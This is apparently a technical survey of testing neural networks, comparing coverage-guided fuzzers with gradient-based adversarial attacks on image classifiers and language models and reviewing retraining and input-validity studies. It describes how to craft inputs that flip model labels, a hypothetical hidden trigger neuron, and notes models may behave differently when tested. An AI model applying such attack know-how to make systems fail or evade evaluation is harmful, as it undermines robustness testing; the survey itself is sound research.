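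DeepHunter's figures are even less consistent. In that later experiment, the original LeNet-1 labelled about 88% of DeepHunter's images correctly, whereas the table implies 7.5%. Yan and colleagues don't explain the gap. Perhaps one set contains images that the fuzzer saved after many attempts, and the other contains every image it produced. A fuzzer's success rate means little unless we know which images the rate includes.

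The sizes of the changes are also hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues state that both methods could change a pixel by at most 0.2 of its range, but PGD's changes on digits and all of DeepHunter's changes exceed this. A change of more than 3 is impossible if pixels run from 0 to 1, so the figures for photographs are probably on another scale, and the apparent hundredfold difference there is unreliable.

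Yan and colleagues say DeepHunter's changes are large because it rotates, shifts and stretches images. Shifting a white digit by one pixel on a black background turns some pixels from black to white. That is the largest change possible by this measure, although the digit looks the same. They concede that the measure isn't ideal for such changes.

The two methods therefore tested different invariants. PGD tested whether the label stays the same when each pixel changes slightly, and DeepHunter tested a broader invariant that also covers rotation, blurring and changes in brightness. The results show that PGD breaks its invariant more reliably than DeepHunter breaks its own, but not that a gradient search would be better at finding rotations that change the label.

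The group also compared the methods by number of images rather than by computation, and a single PGD image can take dozens of gradient steps. They did not run DeepHunter with its coverage feedback switched off, a test that would have shown whether coverage was helping the fuzzer.

Yan and colleagues got clearer evidence about coverage from another experiment, in which they modified the gradient attack to limit how much its images could change the coverage. The attack still succeeded almost 100% of the time on every network, so a search can find violations without reaching new coverage units, as happened at seed c in the example network.

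They also added ordinary PGD images to a test set, ten at a time. Most coverage figures rose quickly and then levelled off, even though nearly every new image was another violation. One figure, the number of distinct patterns formed by the two most active neurons in each layer, kept rising almost linearly. But it rose just as fast when they added the unaltered seeds, so it mostly reflected the number of images.

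### Retraining on each method's tests

Yan and colleagues added failing inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data and retrained the networks, which is the nearest equivalent to correcting code after a test fails. They did this separately with coverage-guided tests and with tests generated by PGD, then measured each retrained network against both kinds of test.

| Networks | Retrained on | Change in accuracy on DeepHunter's images | Accuracy on PGD's images |
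|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (3) | Coverage-guided tests | +1.1 to +2.4 points | 0% |
| Digits (3) | PGD's tests | +0.2 to +3.4 points | 9.6% to 30.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Coverage-guided tests | +1.4 points | 0.1% |
| ResNet-20 | PGD's tests | −1.7 points | 36.6% |
| House numbers (3) | Coverage-guided tests | +5.1 to +6.9 points | 0% to 1.1% |
| House numbers (3) | PGD's tests | −4.8 to −5.2 points | 44.6% to 50.6% |

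Retraining on coverage-guided tests gave almost no protection against PGD. Retraining on PGD's tests greatly improved protection against PGD but slightly reduced accuracy on DeepHunter's images, except on digits, where accuracy rose slightly. A developer who retrains on one method's violations and then tests with the same method could therefore overestimate how much the model has improved.

Some of the retraining went badly, which weakens the comparison. VGG-16, which the table omits, fell to 10% accuracy on ordinary photographs after retraining on coverage-guided tests, no better than guessing among ten labels. ResNet-20 lost 16 percentage points on ordinary photographs. After PGD retraining, accuracy against PGD on digits was far below the 89% or more that Mądry and colleagues' network kept at the same limit. The LeNet networks may be too small to do as well.

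Yan and colleagues also examined whether training data with higher coverage produces a more robust network. In each of ten rounds, they added the 250 altered images that raised coverage most, retrained the network, and took eleven measurements, including how often attacks succeeded and how much successful attacks changed the images. None of the eleven improved steadily as coverage rose. Across all the networks, the correlations between coverage and these measurements lay between −0.4 and 0.4.

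Steady improvement is a strict standard, since one bad round fails it. The 2,500 added images were also few compared with the 60,000 in the digit training set. The weak correlations are better evidence that coverage is a poor guide to robustness.

### What the 2022 replication changed

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated these experiments on nine networks and four datasets. They added a deeper network, ResNet-56, and a set of higher-resolution satellite images. They also added the fast gradient sign method to the gradient-based attacks.

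They also split DeepHunter into two versions, one that changes only pixel values (through brightness, contrast, noise and edits to individual pixels) and one that only shifts, scales, shears, rotates or blurs the image. If the second group of changes had been limiting DeepHunter, the first version should have succeeded more often than the full DeepHunter.

The main result held up, with gradient methods producing a significantly higher share of mislabelled images than coverage-driven ones (p < 0.001). (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none.) But Yang and colleagues don't give the success rates, so readers can't tell how large the gap was. The two versions of DeepHunter didn't differ significantly (p = 0.45), so the type of image change doesn't seem to explain why the fuzzer succeeded less often.

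Their most useful addition tested coverage within a single tool. They divided the mislabelled images that DeepHunter produced into those that raised coverage and those that didn't, and retrained networks on each group. If coverage identifies the more valuable tests, the first group should have produced better networks. The differences were not significant on any of the same eleven measurements, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487.

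This comparison isolates the effect of coverage better than the comparison of DeepHunter with PGD, because both groups of images came from the same mutations. In each round, Yang and colleagues also generated tests against the latest retrained network instead of the original one, which is closer to how developers work. The result rules out an advantage large enough to make coverage an obvious choice, though the experiment may have missed a small difference.

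Yang and colleagues confirmed that retraining with gradient methods doesn't protect against coverage-driven tests, and accuracy on those tests fell (p = 0.024). The networks were no better protected against the version of DeepHunter that changes only pixel values, which counts against Yan and colleagues' earlier suggestion that the lack of protection arises because PGD never rotates or blurs an image. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods uncover different defects even when they make the same kinds of change.

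The different defects might simply come from DeepHunter making larger pixel changes, and have little to do with coverage. Its default limit on those changes, 0.2 of the range, is about three times what Yang and colleagues allowed the gradient methods on CIFAR-10 photographs. If they kept that default, DeepHunter could brighten a whole image by more than the network's training had included. Whatever the cause, a tester who runs only PGD will miss failures that DeepHunter can find.

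### Adding a coverage term to an attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing two different tools. They kept the same attack and varied how much it also tried to raise coverage. To the quantity that the attack minimises, they added the term

λ · Σ KL(aₗ, U)

where aₗ is the pattern of activations in layer l, U is a pattern in which all the neurons are equally active, and the sum runs over the chosen layers. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The term penalises layers in which a few neurons are much more active than the rest, so it tends to activate neurons that were inactive. DeepXplore's coverage term, by contrast, raises one neuron at a time.

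The group applied this to the PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, on six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car. They generated 2,095 test suites, each from 100 seeds, with different attack settings and values of λ. For the steering networks, they divided the angles into 2° intervals and treated each as a label. The table shows the average success rate, which is the share of seeds the network got wrong after the attack.

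| Weight λ | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 35% |

Success dropped most when the term was first switched on, and it continued to fall as the term's weight increased. Coverage rose only modestly. At a threshold of 0.2, the original images covered 23% of neurons on average, and the attacks raised that figure by about a sixth. On one of the steering networks, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 fell by an average of 16%.

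These results are weaker evidence against coverage than they may seem, because adding any second goal to a search can divert it from the first. In the example network, for instance, an ordinary attack that may change each input by at most 0.04 from seed c finds a violation at (0.61, 0.54), where s is −0.01 and the class is B.

Suppose the search is also weighted very strongly toward even activations. Within this square h2 is always zero, so the activations are most even when h1 equals h3, which happens only when x2 is 0.5. The search keeps x2 there and lowers x1 to 0.61, where s is 0.03 and the class is still A, so it misses a violation it could have reached. Any other strong weighting toward x2 = 0.5 would have had the same effect.

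The experiment did not include a control with an extra term of similar strength unrelated to coverage, so it shows that pursuing coverage hurts results, but not that it hurts them more than another second goal would. About 23% of all the test suites had a success rate of 100%, so the coverage term doesn't always prevent success.

Harel-Canada and colleagues then calculated the correlation between coverage and success across the suites. Eight networks, two attacks and four coverage thresholds gave 64 possible correlations. Only two were both positive and strong, which they define as 0.7 or more. Overall, 33 were negative, 23 were positive and 8 had no value.

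Some of the positive correlations were substantial, though. The two strong ones, 0.76 and 0.75, came from a ten-layer digit network under the Carlini-Wagner attack. On ResNet-56, five of the eight correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59. But DenseNet-121, a photograph classifier, had a correlation of −0.83 at threshold 0 under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Even for one network and attack, the sign could depend on the threshold. The ten-layer network's correlation went from −0.67 at threshold 0 to 0.76 at threshold 0.2.

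Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude in their abstract that increasing coverage makes it harder to generate an effective test suite. Their correlations support a weaker conclusion, that neuron coverage doesn't reliably predict how many defects a suite finds. They themselves describe the result as a lack of correlation and say they don't consider coverage useless. They also found no strong positive correlation between coverage and defects in suites generated by either DeepXplore or DeepTest, a coverage-guided tool for driving images.

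### Earlier doubts and the evidence for coverage

These experiments followed two sceptical papers from 2019. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, as Yan and colleagues summarise it, Zenan Li and others argued that the defects credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial part of the search. The same objection applies to DeepXplore's joint objective. Dong and colleagues, in the paper that defines local robustness, found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that both groups generated their tests with standard attacks, which don't try to raise coverage, and they added a coverage term to their own attacks to address this.

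The main early evidence for coverage came from Ma and colleagues, who found that adding adversarial images to a test set raised coverage on most of their criteria. If inputs that cause errors reach parts of the network that ordinary inputs don't, aiming for those parts might be a good way to find errors. But the added images doubled the size of the test set, and all of them were altered. Altering an image might raise coverage whether or not it causes an error, and testing this requires altered inputs that don't cause errors.

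### Coverage in language models

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on language models in *Antidote or Placebo?*. They applied seven coverage criteria to openly available models, the largest being a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters (numbers set by training, such as weights). The criteria included neuron coverage, the boundary criteria, NLC and a newer criterion based on cause-and-effect links between neurons in different layers. The tasks were translation, summarisation and four kinds of text classification.

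The researchers began with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. Small changes to letters or words left the model's answer unchanged in one set and made it wrong in the other. For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" in a question did not change the answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" did. They then added each set to the originals and compared the coverage.

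Harmless and harmful changes raised coverage by nearly the same amount. On models that generate text one word at a time, such as LLaMA, harmless changes raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and harmful ones by 22.1. On models that first encode the whole input and then generate an output, the increases were 20.8 points for harmless changes and 19.9 for harmful ones.

The harmful set's average advantage is 0.28 percentage points in the results section but 0.32 in the abstract. Based on the totals in the results section, the harmless set produced about 97% as much extra coverage as the harmful one. Most of the rise that Ma and colleagues saw in image classifiers may therefore also have come from adding new inputs of any kind, but confirming this would require the same test on images.

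The small difference seems to be real for some criteria. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five subsamples, and 16 of the 26 differences they could test were statistically significant, but none of the differences for NLC was significant. NLC fell in all 13 combinations of model and attack when they added the harmful texts, which confirms for language models that this measure can drop when a test set grows. At a threshold of 0.5, the original texts already covered 99.9% of the neurons in BERT, an older model for classifying text, so neuron coverage had almost no room to rise.

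Coverage was much better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two less varied sets, one the same size and one larger, which they made by repeatedly altering a small number of texts. Coverage ranked the three sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. In a further test, coverage should have been highest for texts from two classes, lower for the same number from one class, and lowest for half as many from that class. It followed this order in 30 of 33 cases. A developer could therefore use coverage to choose a varied sample for labelling, even if it does little to predict which texts the model will get wrong.

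The last experiment tested coverage as a guide for a fuzzer. The fuzzer generated 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The coverage-guided versions kept any altered text that raised coverage and altered it again. The table shows how many of the 10,000 texts changed the model's answer.

| Guidance | Texts that changed the answer | Gain over random changes |
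|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 points |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 2.26 points |
| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 | 2.12 points |
| All three | 2,045 | 4.56 points |

The reported gain is 4.56% in the abstract but 3.35% in the introduction. The results support the abstract's figure if it means percentage points and refers to all three criteria together. Nothing in the table corresponds to 3.35. In relative terms, the combined version found 29% more violations than random changes did. Neuron coverage alone found 15 more in 10,000, a difference that chance could easily produce.

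On translation and summarisation, the fuzzer searched for inputs that lowered BLEU, a score based on how many word sequences a model's output shares with a reference text. Random changes lowered it by 7.11%, each criterion alone by 7.56% to 7.94%, and the criteria combined by 10.65%.

In Yan and colleagues' image classifiers, boundary coverage and strong-activation coverage had a correlation of 0.94, which isn't surprising since one measures half of what the other does. It is therefore doubtful that these two criteria capture different aspects of the model's behaviour, though Ren and colleagues believe that all three criteria do and that this is why they work well together.

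Another explanation is that the combined version keeps a text if any of the three criteria rises, so it keeps more texts and alters them further. The random version seems to have started from the original texts each time. Some of the gain may therefore come from accumulated changes, as with TensorFuzz. Neither comparison had a control that kept texts at random.

Guidance by all three criteria took about 265 seconds on classification and more than two hours on translation and summarisation. At the random version's rate, a tester would need about 12,900 random texts to find 2,045 violations, roughly 2,900 more texts than the guided version used. Ren and colleagues don't give a time for the random version, so it isn't clear which version would finish first.

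This experiment shows that coverage can improve on random changes, but it doesn't compare coverage with adversarial search. Ren and colleagues built their set of harmful texts using attacks such as one that replaces influential words until the model's answer changes. Those attacks would have been an obvious competitor, but the researchers didn't include them in the fuzzing comparison.

### The comparisons side by side

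| Study | Models | Measure of success | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 8 image classifiers | Share of generated images that the network mislabelled | DeepHunter 61.7% to 94.4%, PGD 88.7% to 100% | The methods had different allowed sets, and computation wasn't matched |
| Yang and colleagues | 9 image classifiers | Share of generated images that the network mislabelled; robustness after retraining | Gradient methods succeeded more often; tests that raised coverage were no better for retraining | No success rates given; a small benefit from coverage could have gone unnoticed |
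| Harel-Canada and colleagues | 6 image classifiers, 2 steering networks | Share of seeds that the network got wrong after the attack | Average success fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on coverage rose; 2 of 64 correlations were strong and positive | No control with a different second goal |
| Ren and colleagues, altered texts | Language models up to 7 billion parameters | Extra coverage from harmful changes compared with harmless ones | About 0.3 percentage points | Measures how coverage responds to errors, not how well a search finds them |
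| Ren and colleagues, fuzzing | Language models up to 7 billion parameters | Share of generated texts that changed the model's answer | 15.9% with random changes, 20.5% with three criteria | No adversarial search in the comparison, and accumulated changes may explain part of the gain |

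## Why searching for violations tends to find more

On image classifiers, gradient attacks usually broke the small-change rule more reliably than coverage-guided fuzzers did. Attacks are guided by the violation score and fuzzers by coverage, but this may explain only part of the difference. The two kinds of tool also change their inputs in different ways, and many coverage tools include an adversarial search.

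### Following a stand-in

An adversarial search pursues violations directly, whereas raising coverage helps only if new coverage and violations tend to turn up together.

In the example network, increasing coverage sometimes leads to a violation. Seeds a and b leave h3 uncovered at a threshold of 0.5. Since h3 is max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), a coverage-driven generator will raise both inputs to activate it. Activating h3 always adds to s, which moves class B inputs toward the boundary and class A inputs away from it. From seed c, which is in class A, the furthest the generator can go is (0.75, 0.60), where s has risen from 0.15 to 0.35, so it has moved away from a violation. If it starts instead at (0.58, 0.52), where s is −0.08 and the class is B, the same change leads to (0.68, 0.62), where s is 0.12 and the class is A, so it finds a violation.

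Something similar may explain why Harel-Canada and colleagues found negative correlations between coverage and success on some networks and positive ones on others. The tools do raise coverage. In *DeepHunter*, for example, the fuzzer raised coverage of activations outside the training range from 0.04% to 3.1% on the classifier VGG-16. But a generator can raise coverage and still make little progress towards a violation.

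### Correct and incorrect inputs share internal states

Code coverage works partly because inputs that run the same part of a program tend to succeed or fail together. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) call this homogeneity in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*. (They also credit diversity, since high coverage pushes tests into unusual cases where rare errors may occur.) Suppose a ticket program should halve the fare for anyone under 18 but multiplies it by 0.6 instead. Every child's fare is wrong, so one test of that branch exposes the mistake and a second adds little. There are exceptions, such as a line that divides by x − 7 and fails only when x is 7, but a branch usually does one recognisable job.

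A neuron usually doesn't. At seeds a and c, h1 and h3 are active and h2 is not. The same is true at (0.58, 0.52), where h1 is 0.06 and h3 is 0.10, so

s = 2 · 0.06 + 0.10 − 0.3 = −0.08

This point is within 0.1 of seed c on both inputs, and its class is B. It violates the invariant but activates the same neurons as c and a. Of all the inputs with this activation pattern, 95.5% are in class A and 4.5% are in class B. A generator that requires one test per pattern will probably produce one from class A, and further tests with the same pattern would not increase its coverage.

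Smaller units don't solve the problem. If we divide each neuron's range into ten sections, the three seeds have already reached every section that the violation reaches. Its h1 and h2 are in the lowest section, where b has already put h1 and a has put h2. Its h3 is on the border between two sections, and b and c have reached one each. Only the combination is new, but counting combinations soon becomes unmanageable, as with safety coverage. Li, Cao and colleagues describe this trade-off in general terms: the more precisely a set of internal values predicts whether the model is right, the harder it is for a small sample to represent all of those values.

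They still found internal states useful for estimating a model's accuracy. When they used the activations of the last hidden layer to choose which inputs people should label, they needed about half as many labels as with random sampling for the same precision. But estimating an average is easier than finding rare failures.

Evidence from real networks mostly supports this explanation. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short paper by Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), reports a preliminary exploration of the finely divided space that coverage criteria define. Adversarial examples appeared throughout that space, while natural inputs were sparse. If violations are everywhere, reaching a new region does not make a test input more likely to be near one.

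In language-model experiments by Ren and colleagues, harmless changes also raised coverage almost as much as harmful ones, with some exceptions. On models that generate text one word at a time, harmful changes raised neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for harmless ones. Coverage under the criterion based on cause-and-effect links rose by 0.6 points for harmful changes and 0.1 for harmless ones. Some criteria therefore respond to errors, at least on some models, though the effect is small in absolute terms.

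### Direction matters more as inputs multiply

About 24% of the allowed square around seed c violates the invariant, so a tester picking points at random would need about four tries to find a violation. With only two inputs, a gradient saves little work.

Searching saves a great deal when there are 10,000 inputs. Suppose a score is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1, and each input can change by 0.01 in either direction. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. Changes with random signs mostly cancel, as they did for the colour image with 3,072 values, and typically move the score up or down by only √10,000 × 0.01 = 1.

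If a violation requires the score to rise by 5, the aligned change can cause it by moving each input by 0.0005. A random change that moves each input by the full 0.01 raises the score that much about once in 3.5 million tries.

A search doesn't need a gradient to benefit from this. It can change a few inputs at a time and keep whatever raises the score, as Square Attack does, and the small gains add up. A fuzzer can also build on the changes it keeps, but if it chooses them by coverage, their effects on the violation score may still cancel out. It can still reach a violation by making larger changes, which may partly explain why DeepHunter's images differed so much more from their seeds than PGD's did.

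Coverage tools can use gradients too, as DeepXplore does. But if the direction that raises coverage is unrelated to the weights, then in 10,000 dimensions it will match about half of their signs, and the score will typically move by 1, as with a random change. A direction that matches 55% of the signs would raise the score by 10. Coverage can therefore help even if it is only weakly related to violations, but only if raising it tends to move inputs towards them.

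Real networks aren't linear, and the outputs of networks trained to resist attacks are harder to change. The calculation explains why the direction of a perturbation can matter so much, but it doesn't predict how large the advantage of adversarial search will be on any particular model.

### What does the work inside a coverage tool

The violations a coverage tool finds may come from the adversarial search inside it, as Li, Ma and colleagues argued, or from its mutations. Enough rotation, noise and blurring will eventually make any classifier fail, regardless of which images the fuzzer keeps.

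Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view in support of CAGFuzz, arguing that adversarial examples made without coverage guidance lack a purpose. They say that examples which add no coverage only enlarge the dataset and can bury more useful ones in the queue. But they assume, without showing it, that an example must add coverage to be useful. The violation at (0.58, 0.52) adds none under any criterion that treats each hidden neuron separately and divides its range into ten or fewer sections.

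Separating the effects would take four versions of one tool, with the same seeds, mutations, allowed set, oracle and number of model runs:

| | Coverage feedback off | Coverage feedback on |
|---|---|---|
| Violation score off | Random mutation | Coverage-guided fuzzing |
| Violation score on | Adversarial search | Both together, as in DeepXplore |

If coverage helps, the right-hand version should find more violations in at least one row. The top row would also need a control that keeps mutated inputs at random, at the same rate as the coverage version keeps them. The bottom row would need a control with an extra goal unrelated to coverage.

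Nobody seems to have run all of this on the same models. Ren and colleagues' fuzzing experiment matches the top row, and coverage gave a modest gain there. Harel-Canada and colleagues' attacks match the bottom row, where coverage reduced success. Neither experiment included the controls. The results are compatible with coverage being a weak guide, better than none but worse than the violation score, as we would expect from the high-dimensional argument.

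*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) adds indirect evidence from fuzzers. The study combined seven coverage criteria with three rules for choosing seeds, on four image datasets. The slowest criterion took more than 52 hours on average and the fastest about two, but retraining on the failures each found improved the networks by similar amounts. The seed rule made a more visible difference to the search itself. With TensorFuzz's rule, 7% of seeds led to at least one failure, compared with 65% for DeepHunter's and 78% for a new rule that spreads mutations more evenly.

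If seven quite different criteria lead to similar improvements, which internal states they count probably doesn't matter much. But all 84 combinations used some form of coverage, so the study can't show whether a fuzzer without coverage guidance would have done as well.

### Why coverage-guided fuzzing works on ordinary programs

Coverage-guided fuzzers have found many serious bugs in ordinary software, so something about programs must suit them. A program might read a file and check its first four bytes in order, stopping at the first wrong one, and have a bug that crashes it once the fourth check passes. A byte has 256 possible values, so a random file passes all four checks once in 256⁴ tries, or about 4.3 billion.

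A fuzzer starts with a file in which all four bytes are wrong, and each mutation sets one of the four to a random value. When a mutation gets the first byte right, the program runs a new line of code, so the fuzzer keeps that file and mutates it further. Getting each byte right takes about 1,024 tries (four positions times 256 values), so getting all four right takes about 4,096.

Coverage gives the fuzzer a violation score. The fuzzer must pass the earlier lines to reach the later ones, so each newly covered line brings it closer to the bug. The crash alone can't provide this score, because neither a file with three correct bytes nor a file with none crashes the program.

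An ordinary feed-forward network computes every neuron on every input, so activating one neuron doesn't make a new part of the network reachable. Most classifiers also output how close the second-best label came, so the tester rarely lacks a score to guide the search.

Even for ordinary programs, researchers disagree about whether high coverage shows that a set of tests is good at catching errors. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random sets of tests from those developers had written for five large Java programs. They introduced thousands of small errors into each program and counted how many each set caught. Sets with higher coverage generally caught more, but they also contained more tests. When they compared sets of equal size, the correlation between coverage and errors caught fell. It fell from at least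 0.80 to almost nothing for the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, depending on the size of the set and the type of coverage. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding undertested code but shouldn't be used as a target.

Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which criticises this method partly because developers don't pick tests at random until they have a certain number. The method also has a statistical problem when the outcome is whether a test set catches one particular fault. If 90% of the sets catch it, the correlation between coverage and detection can't exceed about 0.58, however closely the two are related. Fixing the size of the sets makes such lopsided outcomes common.

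Chen and colleagues used 231 real faults and built test sets one test at a time, adding a test only if it raised coverage. These sets were more likely to catch the fault than random sets of the same size. Coverage was therefore useful for choosing tests, but it did not guarantee that a set would catch the fault. When the group cut sets that had caught a fault down to just enough tests to preserve full coverage, many of the smaller sets missed it.

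I find it hard to see these two papers as contradicting each other on the point that matters here.

Choosing tests for the coverage they add can work better than choosing them at random, even if the coverage of a finished set is a poor predictor of how many faults it will catch. The closest equivalent for neural networks is Yang and colleagues' retraining experiment, in which failures that raised coverage had no significant advantage.

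### Where coverage has the better case

Most of the comparisons define a fault as a small pixel change that alters the label. PGD is designed to find such changes, so its success is partly a result of the definition. Vekariya and colleagues drop strict limits on pixel changes because such limits resemble adversarial attacks and may exclude fog, rain, motion blur and changes of lighting. A driver is much more likely to encounter fog than a computed pattern of pixel changes.

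There is also direct evidence that attacks miss some violations. In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) retrained networks on images from two gradient attacks, then tested them on images from three coverage-guided tools. On handwritten digits, the retrained networks labelled 72% to 80% of these images correctly on average, depending on the tool. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the figure was only 14% to 19%.

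This is a good argument against testing with PGD alone, but a weaker one against adversarial search in general, which can use any set of allowed changes. A tester who cares about fog can search over its density, using the same margin between labels as the violation score. But if only fog, rotation and brightness vary, the search has three numbers to choose. Knowing which direction to move then helps much less, and random sampling or a grid might do almost as well. The case for search is strongest where many inputs can change independently, which is also where researchers have mostly tested it.

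Some faults, such as the "not a number" fault that TensorFuzz found, give a search no signal that it is getting closer. Odena and Goodfellow wanted new coverage to move the search gradually towards a bad state, much as it does in the four-byte program.

A hidden trigger makes the point more sharply. Suppose an image classifier contains the neuron

t = max(0, p1 + p2 + … + p10 − 9.5)

where p1 to p10 are ten pixels with values from 0 to 1, and an active t pushes the label strongly towards "seven". Suppose too that the invariant lets any ten pixels change freely. On ordinary images t is zero and so is its slope, so the gradient of the violation score contains no trace of the trigger. A coverage report, on the other hand, lists t as a neuron that no test has activated. A generator that raises the sum inside the max will brighten all ten pixels and set off the trigger.

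In this case, coverage works better than a search guided only by the violation score, but it is unclear how often real faults look like this. A neuron can stay inactive for harmless reasons, and a fault spread over hundreds of neurons wouldn't show up as a single gap in coverage.

Coverage was also meant to indicate when a tester has done enough, which search doesn't attempt to do. A coverage figure at least describes what the tests have exercised, while a search that finds no violations shows only that it found none. But the problem of shared internal states also affects the coverage figure, so the example network reaches full neuron coverage while a violation near seed c remains undiscovered.

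### RobOT's replacement for coverage

Wang and colleagues accept that testers need a measure of how useful a test is, but they base it on the loss instead of on coverage. Their first-order loss estimates how much further the loss could rise within the allowed set. For a seed x, a test x′ and a limit of ε on each input, it is

FOL(x′) = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

Here g is the gradient at x′, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If the slopes are constant, the first term is the most the loss can rise from the seed, and the second is how much of that rise the test has produced. A value near zero means the test is close to the worst point that small steps can reach.

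We can compute this measure for the example network by using the violation score in place of the loss. Around seed c the gradient is (−3, 1), so with ε = 0.1 the first term is 0.4. The measure is 0.4 at the seed, 0.17 at (0.58, 0.52) and 0 at (0.55, 0.60), which is the worst point in the square. Unlike a count of active neurons, it distinguishes all three points.

For limits on straight-line distance, Wang and colleagues leave out the second term and use only ε times the length of the gradient. In the example, this gives about 0.32 wherever the slopes stay the same, even at the worst point. On a real network, the simpler formula still shows where the loss levels off, but the loss can also level off far from any violation, for example when the network is so confident that its gradient rounds to zero.

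RobOT's fuzzer is an adversarial search with a rule for variety. It follows the gradient of an objective that combines first-order loss with a term that favours a different label. It keeps tests whose first-order loss is either very small or higher than before, so that retraining uses both strong and weak examples.

Wang and colleagues gave it the same time as ADAPT, a coverage-guided tool, and then retrained networks on the label-changing images each method found. The table shows averages over four image datasets. Robustness here means accuracy on images generated by the fast gradient sign method and PGD.

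| Time | Images found, RobOT | Images found, ADAPT | Robustness gain, RobOT | Robustness gain, ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3,313 | 4,480 | 29.31% | 15.95% |
| 10 minutes | 6,712 | 9,026 | 38.60% | 24.26% |
| 20 minutes | 13,667 | 17,864 | 51.10% | 34.17% |

ADAPT, the coverage-guided tool, found about a third more violations than RobOT, which goes against the general pattern. Wang and colleagues say that ADAPT tends to produce many tests around the same seed, which raises the raw count, and that not all of these tests help in retraining. Retraining on RobOT's images improved robustness more on every dataset, but the two attacks used to measure robustness also work by raising the loss, so the measurement favours a method built around the loss. Wang and colleagues don't report a run of their fuzzer without the first-order term, which would have shown whether the improvement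 came from the new measure or from the ordinary push towards another label.

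## Checking that a found violation is real

ADAPT found about a third more label-changing images than RobOT, but a changed label is a violation only if the image still shows what its seed showed. A reported violation can be false because the input is meaningless or outside the allowed set, because the relation doesn't hold for that input, or because the oracle is wrong. Violations in language models are harder to check because a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

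### What people see in generated images

Suppose a tester brightens road scenes to test a network that steers a car, and the steering angle jumps once the picture is almost white. Nobody could tell where the road goes from such a picture, so the jump isn't evidence of a fault. To screen out such cases, the tester can measure the total change from the original image and reject any image that exceeds a limit. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that the pixel-changing tools they studied either had no limit or limited only each separate change, so small changes could add up to an unrecognisable image.

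An image can also be clear and still not fit the relation. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a classifier is right to change its label, and the rule that rotation keeps the label is wrong for that input. Paraphrases have the same problem. "I can't recommend this hotel enough" is praise, but a program that drops "enough" as filler turns it into a complaint. A tester can narrow the relation, for example to rotations of at most 15°, but it is hard to foresee every exception, so someone has to look at the results.

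Riccio and Tonella had 220 people judge whether images from five generators were valid, using only images that a classifier had mislabelled. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, partly to raise neuron coverage. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal numbers of a generative model, a network trained to produce new images like those in its training data. DeepJanus redraws a digit from a description of its outline. Every image was supposed to show a 5. Two people looked at each image and chose a digit or "not a digit", and the image counted as valid if both recognised a digit. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two people disagreed.

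In the table, the "still a 5" columns give shares of the valid images.

| Generator | Handwritten digits, valid | Handwritten digits, still a 5 | House numbers, valid | House numbers, still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

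People could recognise most of the images, although DeepXplore's brightness change had turned some almost entirely white or black. The bigger problem was that the digit had often changed. On average, only 38% of the valid house-number images still showed a 5. For Sinvad, 90% of the images were valid and 9% of those still showed a 5, so only about 8 in 100 reported errors were definitely errors. The classifier may have been right about many of the others. For example, people judged one of Sinvad's images to be a 1.

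These figures come from 100 images per tool and a single starting digit, so they may not hold for other digits. On ImageNet photographs, where each tool produced only 20 images, 83% to 100% of the valid ones kept their label.

### Filters built from generative models

Judging thousands of images by hand is slow, so some testers filter them automatically. A common filter is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model whose encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and whose decoder rebuilds the image from that list. A VAE trained on the same images as the classifier rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the filter rejects an image if its rebuilt version falls below a quality threshold.

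Dola and colleagues took a VAE trained on digits, ran it on both digits and pictures of clothes, and set the threshold at the value that best separated the two. The filter wrongly rejected 0.3% of the digits and accepted 1.4% of the clothes. For house numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the invalid images, the error rates were 2.4% and 6.2%. SelfOracle, another filter, doesn't need invalid examples. The tester chooses what share of ordinary images it may reject, such as 1 in 10,000, and gets the threshold from a curve fitted to the VAE's errors on the training data.

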